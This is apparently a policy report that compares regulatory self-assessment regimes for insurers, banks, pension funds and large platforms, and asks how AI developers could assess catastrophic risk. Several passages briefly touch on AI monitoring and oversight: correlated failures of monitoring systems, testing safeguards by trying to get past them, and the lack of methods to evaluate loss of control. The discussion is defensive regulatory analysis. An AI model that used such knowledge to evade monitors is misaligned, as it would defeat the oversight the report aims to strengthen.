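Insurance Core Principle 16 (ICP 16) covers risk management in the global standards for insurance supervision. Under the current version in the IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, a supervisor must require each insurer to carry out an ORSA regularly and make its board and senior managers responsible for it. The ORSA must cover all reasonably foreseeable and relevant material risks. The insurer must also work out what financial resources it needs and whether it can stay in business over a longer period than capital rules usually cover. The supervisor then reviews the ORSA and, where necessary, makes the insurer strengthen its risk management.

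Several features of the EU version appear in ICP 16 only as guidance, which does not bind supervisors. They include reverse stress tests, independent validation and a new ORSA after a significant change in the company's risks.

Many countries lack even the basic requirement that insurers regularly do an ORSA. The IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) covers 67 supervisory authorities, which answered questions about their own rules and practices. A team of supervisors checked the answers. On the ORSA requirement, 64% of authorities scored "observed" and 28% "not observed", with few in between. Only about 42% of the association's members took part, and participation was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 25%, so the true share of countries without the requirement could well be higher.

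Supervisors that require an ORSA usually expect insurers to look three to five years ahead. One country in Western Europe makes insurers with long-term guarantees look 10 to 15 years ahead. A supervisor in the Asia-Oceania region requires every insurer to run reverse stress tests.

The wording is also fairly similar across countries. Bermuda, South Africa and Zimbabwe describe the ORSA in much the same terms as the EU, according to the IAIS. Singapore requires an ORSA at least once a year and explicitly includes liquidity, meaning whether the insurer will have enough cash when claims fall due. Switzerland also requires an annual ORSA, in which insurers must evaluate whether their risk management is adequate and effective.

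### The United States: large insurers only

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws for the states to enact. An NAIC committee adopted the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) in September 2012. Hausruckinger and Hanika report that it took effect in 2015 and that every state has since adopted at least part of it.

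The EU requires an ORSA from every insurer under Solvency II, but the US rules exempt smaller companies. Under the Rhode Island General Laws' *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Act*, for example, an insurer is exempt only if its annual premiums are below $500 million and its group's are below $1 billion. An insurer with $300 million of premiums in a group with $1.2 billion must therefore still be part of an ORSA.

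Insurers that outgrow the exemption get time to prepare. An insurer that crossed the threshold at the end of 2027 would first have to report on 2028, and could file that report as late as December 2029 unless its state set an earlier date. A state's insurance commissioner can sometimes require an ORSA sooner. In North Carolina, for example, *G.S. 58-10-725* lets the commissioner require one from an exempt insurer that shows signs of financial trouble.

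Size is a reasonable test in insurance because a small insurer's failure harms fewer policyholders. It would be a poorer test for AI developers because a small company could release a dangerous model. Two years is also a long time to wait for a first report from a fast-growing company.

#### The three-part report

The guidance manual attached to the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) divides the yearly report into three sections:

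1. The insurer describes how it manages risk, including who is responsible, how it identifies risks and what limits it has set.
2. It assesses each of its main risks in both normal and stressed conditions, and describes the controls on them.
3. It sets out how much capital the group needs for those risks, now and over its business plan, and compares this with the capital it has.

The chief risk officer or another responsible executive must sign the report to confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the company applies the risk management process described in the report and has given a copy to its board or a board committee. The signer doesn't have to vouch for the report's conclusions.

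US insurers have more freedom than EU insurers in how they assess themselves. They can choose their own measure of capital, and state regulators do not believe that one set of stress tests would suit every company, though a commissioner may suggest some. Unlike EU insurers, US insurers don't have to compare their own risks with the assumptions behind a standard formula. Hausruckinger and Hanika describe the US version as more focused on process and governance, and the EU version as more closely tied to capital rules. State law keeps the US reports confidential.

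#### What the freedom has led to

In 2025 the NAIC asked insurers, trade associations and regulators for feedback on its manual and received 25 responses. One respondent, who had talked to other health insurers, said that reports ran from a handful of pages to more than 500, and that their length did not always match the size or complexity of the company. Regulators rarely let companies take material out once they had included it, so the reports kept growing. A regulator, by contrast, complained that because the manual asked for a "high-level summary", some companies had removed much of the information that supervisors wanted to see.

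These complaints come from a small group that chose to respond, so they don't show how common either problem is. But both would be easy to repeat with AI developers. In July 2026 the regulators amended the manual to ask insurers to summarise how much each material risk adds to their capital needs. The life insurers' association had reservations about this, and another insurer had warned in the survey that detailed requests were eroding the "own" in ORSA.

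Some evidence also suggests that the ORSA changed little at first. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite a 2015 survey by the Casualty Actuarial Society, in which insurers' most common reason for doing an ORSA was to comply with regulation. 77% of companies reported that it had led to no changes or only minor ones in how they assessed their capital, and 84% reported little or no effect on how they allocated capital internally. In a survey of Spanish insurers a year later, 71.8% of 80 respondents saw great value in the ORSA for risk culture and decisions. But that survey measured opinions, while the American one came closer to measuring what companies did. Both surveys date from the first years of the rules, about a decade ago.

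### Peru: a first attempt with fixed templates

Peru's insurance supervisor took a more prescriptive approach in its first ORSA pilot, in 2024. According to the IAIS, it gave insurers standard templates and required results for three kinds of scenario:

- **Baseline:** Each insurer calculated its capital requirement with the country's standard risk-based model.
- **Free:** Insurers could use their own models. In this first round they did so mainly for spread risk, the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand a higher return for lending to riskier borrowers.
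- **Interest rates:** Insurers tested rises of one and two percentage points, and falls of the same size.

A hypothetical life insurer shows why it was worth testing both a rise and a fall in interest rates. Suppose it holds bonds worth 100 million soles, whose value changes by about 7% for each percentage point move in rates. It owes customers 90 million soles, but most of this is due later than the bond payments, so its value changes by about 10% per point. If rates fall by two points, the bonds gain 14 million and the debts grow by 18 million, which cuts own funds (assets minus debts) from 10 million soles to 6 million. If rates rise by two points, own funds grow by roughly 4 million, so a company that tested only a rise would miss the risk.

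The templates made the results easier to compare and analyse. Market risk and life insurance risk were the most material risks that insurers measured, while business risk and reputational risk stood out among those they assessed in words. Insurers also proposed remedies, such as matching the currency of their investments more closely to that of their debts.

But an insurer that starts from the supervisor's model will mostly find the risks already in it. Peru reduced this problem by letting insurers adjust some of the shocks to fit their own risks and by including the free scenario, but insurers' limited use of that scenario suggests they weren't ready to do much with it. Supervisors can phase templates out as reports improve, or introduce them later for smaller companies. For a new kind of assessment, with no earlier reports to copy, starting with a template and one free section seems sensible.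 A supervisor with only a few AI developers to compare would find the comparison hard if each one used its own format.

### Banks: when the assessment can raise the requirement

EU banks carry out an Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP), which is older than the ORSA and closely resembles it. Article 73 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires a bank to assess continually how much capital it needs for the risks it faces or might face. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, expects each of them to assess both whether it would keep meeting its legal capital requirements over at least three years, even under bad conditions, and whether its capital could absorb the economic losses from all its material risks.

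The ICAAP differs from the ORSA mainly in how the supervisor uses it. The supervisor reviews the ICAAP and forms its own view of how much capital the bank needs. If this is more than the general rules require, the supervisor must set an additional requirement for that bank under Article 104a of the directive.

Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are. The general minimum is 8%, or €80 million, but the bank concludes in its ICAAP that it needs €95 million. The supervisor thinks the bank has underestimated its exposure to one industry and raises its binding requirement to €100 million, with further buffers on top. By contrast, Article 45(7) of the Solvency II directive keeps an insurer's ORSA separate from its capital requirement.

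The link gives a bank a strong reason to take its ICAAP seriously, but also a stronger reason than an insurer has to understate its risks. Supervisors therefore check the bank's figure against their own calculations and the figures of similar banks, which is possible because there are many banks and they measure their main risks in similar ways.

An AI supervisor would have far less to compare. If it turned a developer's findings directly into binding restrictions, it would gain a lot of power over the developer but probably get less candid reports. The separation in Article 45(7) looks better suited to an industry where the supervisor depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

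### Pension funds: no common capital rule

The EU's 2016 directive on occupational pension funds, IORP II, has applied since January 2019. It requires a risk management function and an own-risk assessment, much as Solvency II does for insurers, but it sets no Solvency Capital Requirement. Some funds that guarantee benefits themselves must hold a simple solvency margin, and countries have their own funding rules. The directive's preamble rules out an EU capital requirement modelled on Solvency II.

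This was partly because pension funds have other ways to absorb losses. An employer may have to pay in more money, and a fund may be able to stop raising pensions with inflation, or even cut them. These options help the fund survive, but some of them leave members with less money. If inflation is 2% a year and a fund doesn't raise a pension for ten years, the pension loses about 18% of its buying power, even though the fund may have met every legal obligation.

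Article 28 of IORP II deals with this directly. A fund must assess the risks to its members' and pensioners' benefits, taking into account any powers to reduce those benefits or to change how they rise with inflation. It must also assess the following:

- its overall funding needs
- how well its risk management works
- how far it can rely on protection such as the employer's promise of support
- its operational risks
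- new risks such as climate change, if it considers environmental factors when it invests

A fund can do much of this in words. For example, it might conclude that a car manufacturer's promise to cover any shortfall is worth less than it looks, because a recession that hurt the fund's investments would also leave the manufacturer short of money.

This makes the pension assessment a better model for AI than the ORSA in one respect. A fund would have to report the danger to its members even if it could pass all its losses on to them. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on people outside the company.

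The timetable is a worse model. A fund has to repeat the assessment only every three years, or without delay after a significant change in its risks. A fund that made its first assessment in January 2019 and had no such change would have made two more by the end of 2026. The directive doesn't require funds to have the assessment audited externally or to publish it, which is partly why there is little public evidence on how good the first rounds were.

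In 2016 EIOPA advised the EU to require a standardised risk assessment from pension funds, based on a common balance sheet but with no capital requirement attached. Lawmakers did not include this in IORP II. As a result, a supervisor can read each fund's assessment but may struggle to compare it with others, especially across borders.

### Large online platforms: harm to the public

The closest existing parallel to a catastrophic-risk self-assessment is outside finance, in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, TikTok and Google Search are among them. The companies that run these services must assess the harm the services could do to society, whether or not that harm would cost the companies anything.

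#### What a platform has to do

Under Article 34, a platform must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. The law groups them into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

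The platform must consider how severe and how likely each risk is, and how its own design contributes. A video platform, for example, must examine whether its recommendation system steers teenagers towards content about self-harm. Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The law sets no acceptable level of risk, so there is no equivalent of an insurer's solvency ratio for settling disputes.

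A platform must also assess these risks before it introduces any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. In April 2024 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok under this rule. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw them from the EU legally binding.

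The TikTok Lite case is a good precedent for requiring an assessment before an AI release. But the Commission could easily see that TikTok Lite was on the market, while a supervisor would find it much harder to notice that a developer had started using a new model internally.

#### Audit and publication

Each platform must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and reports directly to its management body, rather like a key function at an insurer. Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for a yearly audit by an outside organisation. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry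 them out or why it won't.

The law includes rules to keep auditors independent even though platforms choose and pay them. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, their fee can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditors still lack the settled standards that financial auditors have.

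Under Article 42, the platform sends its risk assessment, its measures and the audit report to the Commission and a national authority. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, though it can remove confidential information from the public version. The first platforms had to complete their assessments by late August 2023, but the public did not see most of them until late November 2024, 15 months later. On that timetable, an AI developer would often have replaced its models before the public could read the assessment of them.

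#### What the first rounds showed

In March 2025 the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology and a coalition of other civil society groups published an analysis of the first reports. They found that platforms paid too little attention to risks from their own design, such as recommendation systems built to hold users' attention. The reports listed many safeguards but contained little data on whether they worked, and few signs that platforms had properly consulted the people affected. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, and they may have missed some evidence because they could read only the public versions. But a reader can check for missing data fairly easily, and the groups could make these criticisms only because the reports were published.

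In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace, had made a more basic mistake by not properly assessing the risk of illegal products on its site. Temu's October 2024 assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. A mystery shopping exercise by the Commission indicated that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics.

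Preliminary findings give a company the chance to reply and do not settle the case, but the method is still useful. The Commission collected a small amount of independent evidence and compared it with the report, so it could check the report without rewriting it. An AI supervisor could do the same by trying to get past a sample of the safeguards that a developer described as effective.

### The regimes compared

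In all of these regimes, companies assess their own risks and a supervisor can see the result. Self-assessment does not require a capital rule, since pension funds and platforms do it without a common one. Outside audits and publication could have made up for the lack of a capital figure, but the EU requires them only of platforms.

| Regime | Who or what it protects | Capital rule behind it? | Frequency | Who checks it | Who reads it |
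|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurers (ORSA) | Policyholders | Yes, but the ORSA does not set it | Yearly, or every two years for small and non-complex insurers from 2027; also after a significant change | National supervisor | Board and supervisor |
| US insurers (ORSA) | Policyholders | Yes, but the ORSA does not set it | Yearly, for larger insurers | State regulators | Board and regulators |
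| Peruvian insurers (2024 pilot) | Policyholders | A standard model serves as the reference | First pilot in 2024 | National supervisor | Supervisor |
| EU banks (ICAAP) | Depositors and the financial system | Yes, and the supervisor's review can raise it | Ongoing; supervisors usually review large banks yearly | Supervisor | Board and supervisor |
| EU pension funds (own-risk assessment) | Members and pensioners | No common risk-based rule | Every three years and after a significant change | National supervisor | Board and supervisor |
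| Very large online platforms (DSA) | Users and the wider public | No | Yearly and before critical new features | Outside auditor and European Commission | Management, authorities and, with some parts removed, the public |

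## Assessing catastrophic AI risk without a capital requirement

Large online platforms must assess the harm they could do to society, but the law does not say how much harm is acceptable. An insurer has a clearer target because it can measure most of its risks against its capital. An AI developer that copied the ORSA would need another standard to measure its risks against.

### What capital does for an insurer

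The home insurer in the earlier example faced storms, software flaws and the possible failure of a reinsurer. These events have little in common, but all would cost the company money, so its staff could express the losses in euros, add them together and see that a storm was the largest threat.

Capital also gives the company a minimum to measure itself against. After a bad storm, the home insurer would still meet its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) but fall below its board's own higher minimum.

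Finally, capital makes the owners bear the loss. The home insurer has €160 million of own funds and no subordinated debt, so its shareholders bear the first €160 million of losses. Directors who understate a risk endanger the money of the shareholders who appointed them.

### Why a developer's money can't do the same

Mass harm to outsiders has no market price. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, lost privacy and damage to democracy. The study asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and uses five levels of severity instead of a price. Even its financial scale has a gap between "severe" losses of up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses of $100 billion or more.

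A regulator could choose a price for each death anyway. At €3 million, an event that killed 100,000 people would cost €300 billion. Few companies could set that much aside, and the money could not undo the deaths.

The owners would also escape most of the loss, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a developer is worth €50 billion and could cause a €500 billion disaster. A new safeguard would cost €1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of the disaster by one percentage point. It would save society an expected €5 billion a year but save the owners at most €0.5 billion, so owners who considered only their own money would reject it.

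Ziosi and colleagues contrast two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. An ORSA is closer to the ISO 31000 definition, while a self-assessment of catastrophic risk needs the Guide 51 definition.

### What could take capital's place

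#### A limit on yearly probability

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers commit to a risk tolerance, a level of risk they will not exceed. They prefer to express this as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. On that measure, a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths equals a 0.01% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths, since both come to ten expected deaths a year. Many people would still consider the risk of the larger disaster worse, so a regulator might want a separate limit for each level of severity.

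When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would accept a limit on the probability of a described event. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Other industries already have such limits. In the United States, the aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear operators must keep the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. In both industries, a government agency sets the limit and companies must show that they meet it.

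A probability limit sets a pass mark and lets a supervisor compare developers on one type of harm. It doesn't measure deaths and rigged elections in the same unit, or make the owners pay when the limit proves wrong. The regulator must also decide whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be nearly 40%.

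#### Capability thresholds with matching safeguards

Nobody can measure a model's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe, so developers tend to test for signs of danger instead. They define a dangerous ability and decide which safeguards must be in place once a model has it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this approach in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR later counted 12 developers that had published such policies.

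Campos and colleagues would tie each threshold to the risk tolerance. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The tolerance and the test score together determine how strong the safeguards must be. If the developer couldn't make them that strong, it would have to pause development. Campos and colleagues want developers to make these decisions before the final training run, when they face less pressure to meet a release date.

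A reviewer can learn little about risk from a threshold unless the company also states how much risk it will tolerate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that companies' frameworks often don't explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. Companies have revised their frameworks since then, but a reviewer should still look for that figure first.

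Thresholds are practical because staff can check them on any given day, but they can't be added up. A model could stay just below ten separate thresholds, and the board would still not know the model's total risk.

#### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The UK's nuclear regulator relies on safety cases more than on numerical limits. According to Behrens and Özcan, an operator must set out the hazards and show that the cost of reducing risk any further would be disproportionate to the benefit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to add safety cases to their frameworks.

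This method can cover dangers that have no good test. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a cyberattack alone, or that it can but the company's monitoring would catch the attack in time. The reviewer can then challenge those specific claims.

But a developer that is 99% sure of each of ten independent claims can be only about 90% sure of a conclusion that depends on all of them. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be 99.99% sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues also warn that simple ways of combining claims often wrongly assume that the claims are independent. Two monitoring systems that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

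A safety case has no built-in pass mark. The regulator has to judge whether the argument is strong enough, and has to notice any hazard the developer left out.

#### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurance would at least put somebody's money at risk, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) argues that existing policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because no outsider's money would be at risk.

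Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as US nuclear operators did. Failing that, the government could make existing insurers share the risk. An insurer with billions at stake in a handful of companies would have good reason to study how a catastrophe might happen and to inspect its customers. A mutual would be owned by the companies it was supposed to check, although each would have a reason to watch the others.

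Trout finds that insurers price catastrophic risks well enough when they know about them and badly when they don't. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, but they could still charge larger operations more and refuse cover to companies without particular safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but presumably has an interest in the subject.

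AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put money into a fund and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happened. Assuming an expected loss of 2% a year, the proposal puts the yearly cost to developers at 10–14% of the fund. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350–500 million. The 2% is a guess, but selling the bonds would test it. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, the risk might be larger than developers had assumed.

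These sums are small compared with the potential harm. A $500 million fund would cover 0.5% of a $100 billion loss, the threshold for the expert study's "catastrophic" category. Trout's $2 billion would cover 2%, and the $20 billion that Trout considers the limit of commercial insurance would cover 20%. Insurance could compensate some victims and give developers a reason to be careful, but it can't show that the public is safe. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their list of safety measures because it doesn't in itself reduce harm.

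| Method | Common unit | Pass mark | Whose money is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's capital | Money | The SCR and the board's own limit | Shareholders', up to the own funds |
| Limit on yearly probability | Only within one type of harm | Yes, once someone sets it | Nobody's, beyond ordinary legal liability |
| Capability thresholds | None | One for each dangerous ability | Nobody's, beyond ordinary legal liability |
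| Safety case | None | The reviewer's judgement | Nobody's, beyond ordinary legal liability |
| Insurance or bonds | Money, up to the limit of cover | Whether anyone will sell the cover | Insurers' or investors', up to the limit of cover |

A developer could combine a probability limit as the target, thresholds for deciding when to act, and a safety case to explain why the safeguards are good enough.

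### A worked example

Murray and colleagues show how a developer might estimate a yearly risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They make the estimate first for attackers with little or no help from AI, and then for attackers who use a model. So far they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks.

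The invented example here is simpler and could apply to any catastrophe that someone causes deliberately. Suppose there are 20 capable attempts a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the developer's model and a 0.5% chance with it. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

without the model: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

with the model: 20 × 0.005 = 0.10

The model therefore adds 0.08 expected events a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. Suppose the regulator allows each model to add no more than 0.01, or one event a century. Safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk leave 0.008, within the limit, but safeguards that remove 50% leave 0.04, four times the limit.

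For a reverse stress test, suppose the safeguards remove a share s of the added risk. The developer reaches the limit when

0.08 × (1 − s) = 0.01

which gives s = 87.5%. The developer fails if its safeguards remove any less than that, so an estimate of 90% leaves it little room for error.

The developer would need many tests to show that it had even this much room. Suppose testers attack the safeguards 100 times and get through ten times. If the tests are a fair sample of real attacks, the best estimate is that the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that get through runs from about 6% to 17%, and anything above 12.5% breaks the limit. With 1,000 tests and 100 successful attacks, the interval would narrow to about 8–12% and the developer would pass.

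Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Safeguards that blocked 90% of single attempts would then leave about 0.052 expected events a year, more than five times the limit.

#### Changing the inputs tenfold

The number of attempts and their chance of success are much harder to test than the safeguards. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the effect of changing them while the safeguards still remove 90% of the added risk.

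| Assumption | Added events a year, no safeguards | Added events a year, 90% removed | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.08 | 0.008 | 87.5% |
| 2 attempts a year | 0.008 | 0.0008 | None |
| 200 attempts a year | 0.8 | 0.08 | 98.75% |
| 2 attempts, and the model adds a tenth as much to the chance of success | 0.0008 | 0.00008 | None |
| 200 attempts, and the model adds ten times as much to the chance of success | 8 | 0.8 | 99.875% |

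With the same safeguards, the result ranges from 0.00008 to 0.8, a factor of 10,000. The developer needs no safeguards if the lowest figures are right, but a catastrophe is more likely than not within a year if the highest are. So the original answer of 0.008 isn't enough by itself to justify a release.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that the developer would learn more by studying who might attack, and how much the model would help them, than by measuring the safeguards more precisely. The board can also ask whether the company could ever build safeguards that remove 98.75% of the added risk. If it couldn't, the directors should know that the release depends on there being far fewer than 200 attempts a year.

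They should also ask what the developer means by "without the model". Once a competitor has released a similar model, attackers might have a 0.5% chance of success even without the developer's model, and the developer could claim that its model adds nothing. The competitor could claim the same, and neither would take responsibility for the 0.08 events a year that they had added between them. A regulator could prevent this by making every developer compare against a world with little or no AI, as Murray and colleagues do.

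#### Where the estimates come from

For most inputs there is little data, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, discusses the reasons with the others and then estimates again. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work. To save time, the researchers tried using language models as stand-ins for experts, and the results closely matched the estimates of one of two human groups.

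A computer then draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates the risk and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes instead of one figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates very rare, very large losses. It also gives no total for all risks, because they could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios. If testers failed to draw out everything a model can do, the estimates in every scenario would be too low.

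### Starting with self-assessments and adding rules later

A brief search found no published proposal to apply the ORSA to AI developers. The nearest ideas are Campos and colleagues' framework and the insurance schemes. But the IAIS has described how insurance supervisors can start with self-assessments and write quantitative rules later. AI regulators could borrow much of that approach.

The IAIS wrote its July 2026 note for supervisors that do not yet have risk-based capital rules. These supervisors can begin with pilot ORSAs that describe governance and the main risks in words, then add stress tests and projections as insurers gain experience. Meanwhile, supervisors study the reports to see which risks insurers name, which they expect to cost the most and how they protect themselves. Supervisors can then use the most relevant stress tests to set the capital charges in a standard formula.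 The process often takes several years.

An AI regulator could develop a crude standard formula, starting by giving every developer the same scenario and comparing their inputs. If one developer assumed 20 attempts a year and another assumed 200, the regulator would ask both for their reasons. After a few rounds, it might set a single figure for everyone. It could also publish a list of recognised safeguards and how much risk it will assume each one removes.

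To judge what level of risk is acceptable, the IAIS suggests looking at how much capital insurers choose to hold. Their choices are reasonable evidence of prudence, since an insurer's owners lose money if it holds too little. But the risk an AI developer is willing to take mostly shows how much it will impose on other people, so a regulator could not use it to learn what level is acceptable. The regulator should instead set the limit itself, as Campos and colleagues recommend, and use developers' self-assessments to learn how to measure risk against it.

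Risk will be harder to measure in AI than in insurance. Peru's ORSA pilot used the country's existing capital model, and AI has nothing comparable. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed US framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even abilities related to biological and chemical weapons. Under the framework, a government body would develop these methods later, together with the companies it would measure.

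The institute mainly worries that a federal law could displace state AI laws before the new measures exist, leaving a period with no working rules. A regulator that wants to learn from self-assessments should therefore keep existing duties in force while it does so.

### Objections to putting numbers on catastrophe

#### False precision

Because a figure such as 0.008 looks like a measurement, a board may forget that it started as a guess. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent and say the limits of expert estimates there remain underexplored. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

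Collman and colleagues criticise developers harshly, but they still want more numbers. They think a company should state its estimate even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise it, and should update it as knowledge improves. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise and harm stays flat, the model is probably wrong somewhere.

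This reply works well for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to test a forecast, but less well for catastrophes, where the clearest sign of an underestimate would be the disaster itself. For catastrophes, a developer should report the range and the point at which it would fail, such as the 87.5% in the worked example, and give the single best estimate much less prominence.

#### Outcomes nobody can list

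Assessors need a list of possible events before they can assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Regulators know that a new drug might damage the liver and what that damage looks like, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. With AI, some harms may be ones nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, which Carpenter and colleagues, following Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem.

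Under one proposal, one group would write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results and repeat the process with a new scenario. The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spread radioactive material over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction.

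Each round adds events to the list. Writing out every step can also calm exaggerated fears, because a disaster that needs many unlikely steps then looks less probable. Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model, but accept that it cannot remove all the uncertainty.

A regulator could also keep part of the risk limit in reserve for events that nobody has listed. If it reserved half of the 0.01 in the worked example, safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would no longer be enough. They would have to remove 93.75%. The size of the reserve would be arbitrary, but having no reserve means assuming that the list is complete, which is almost certainly wrong.

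#### Judging a risk to other people

Collman and colleagues argue that developers have strong reasons to play down their risks, because an honest assessment might put off investors and lead politicians to question whether the companies should exist. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that belief.

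The worked example shows how little a developer would have to change. With safeguards that remove only 50% of the added risk, it would exceed the limit by a factor of four. But suppose it assumed ten attempts a year instead of 20, and assumed that the model raised the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4. The result would be

10 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.01

and the developer would just meet the limit. When the true figures could be ten times higher or lower, neither change would look outrageous.

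The obvious remedy is for outsiders to supply some of the inputs to the developer's risk assessment. Government agencies probably know more than a developer about who is attempting attacks, and independent experts could estimate how much a model would help the attackers. The developer knows most about its own safeguards, but outside testers could repeat its tests of them.

Under Solvency II, an insurer has both an SCR and its own view of its risk in the ORSA. A developer could likewise calculate its risk twice, once with the regulator's inputs to see whether it meets the limit and once with its own, so that the regulator does not dictate the self-assessment. The developer would gain nothing legally by choosing favourable figures for its own version, and the regulator could ask it to explain any large difference between the two.

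## What AI developers already report, compared with an ORSA

Frontier developers don't carry out an ORSA, but several already assess catastrophic risk and report the results. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both call for such reports. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's voluntary report on the risks of its models, published every few months, comes closest to an ORSA.

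### Reports under the EU code and California's law

| Document | What it covers | When it is due | When the company must update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | How the company assesses and manages systemic risk | Before its first covered model goes on the EU market | After a review at least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| EU model report | One model | When the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | When the reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
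| California framework | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Since 1 January 2026 | After a yearly review; it must publish material changes within 30 days |
| California transparency report | One new or substantially modified model | At or before release | With the next such model |
| California internal-use summary | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | On the same schedule |

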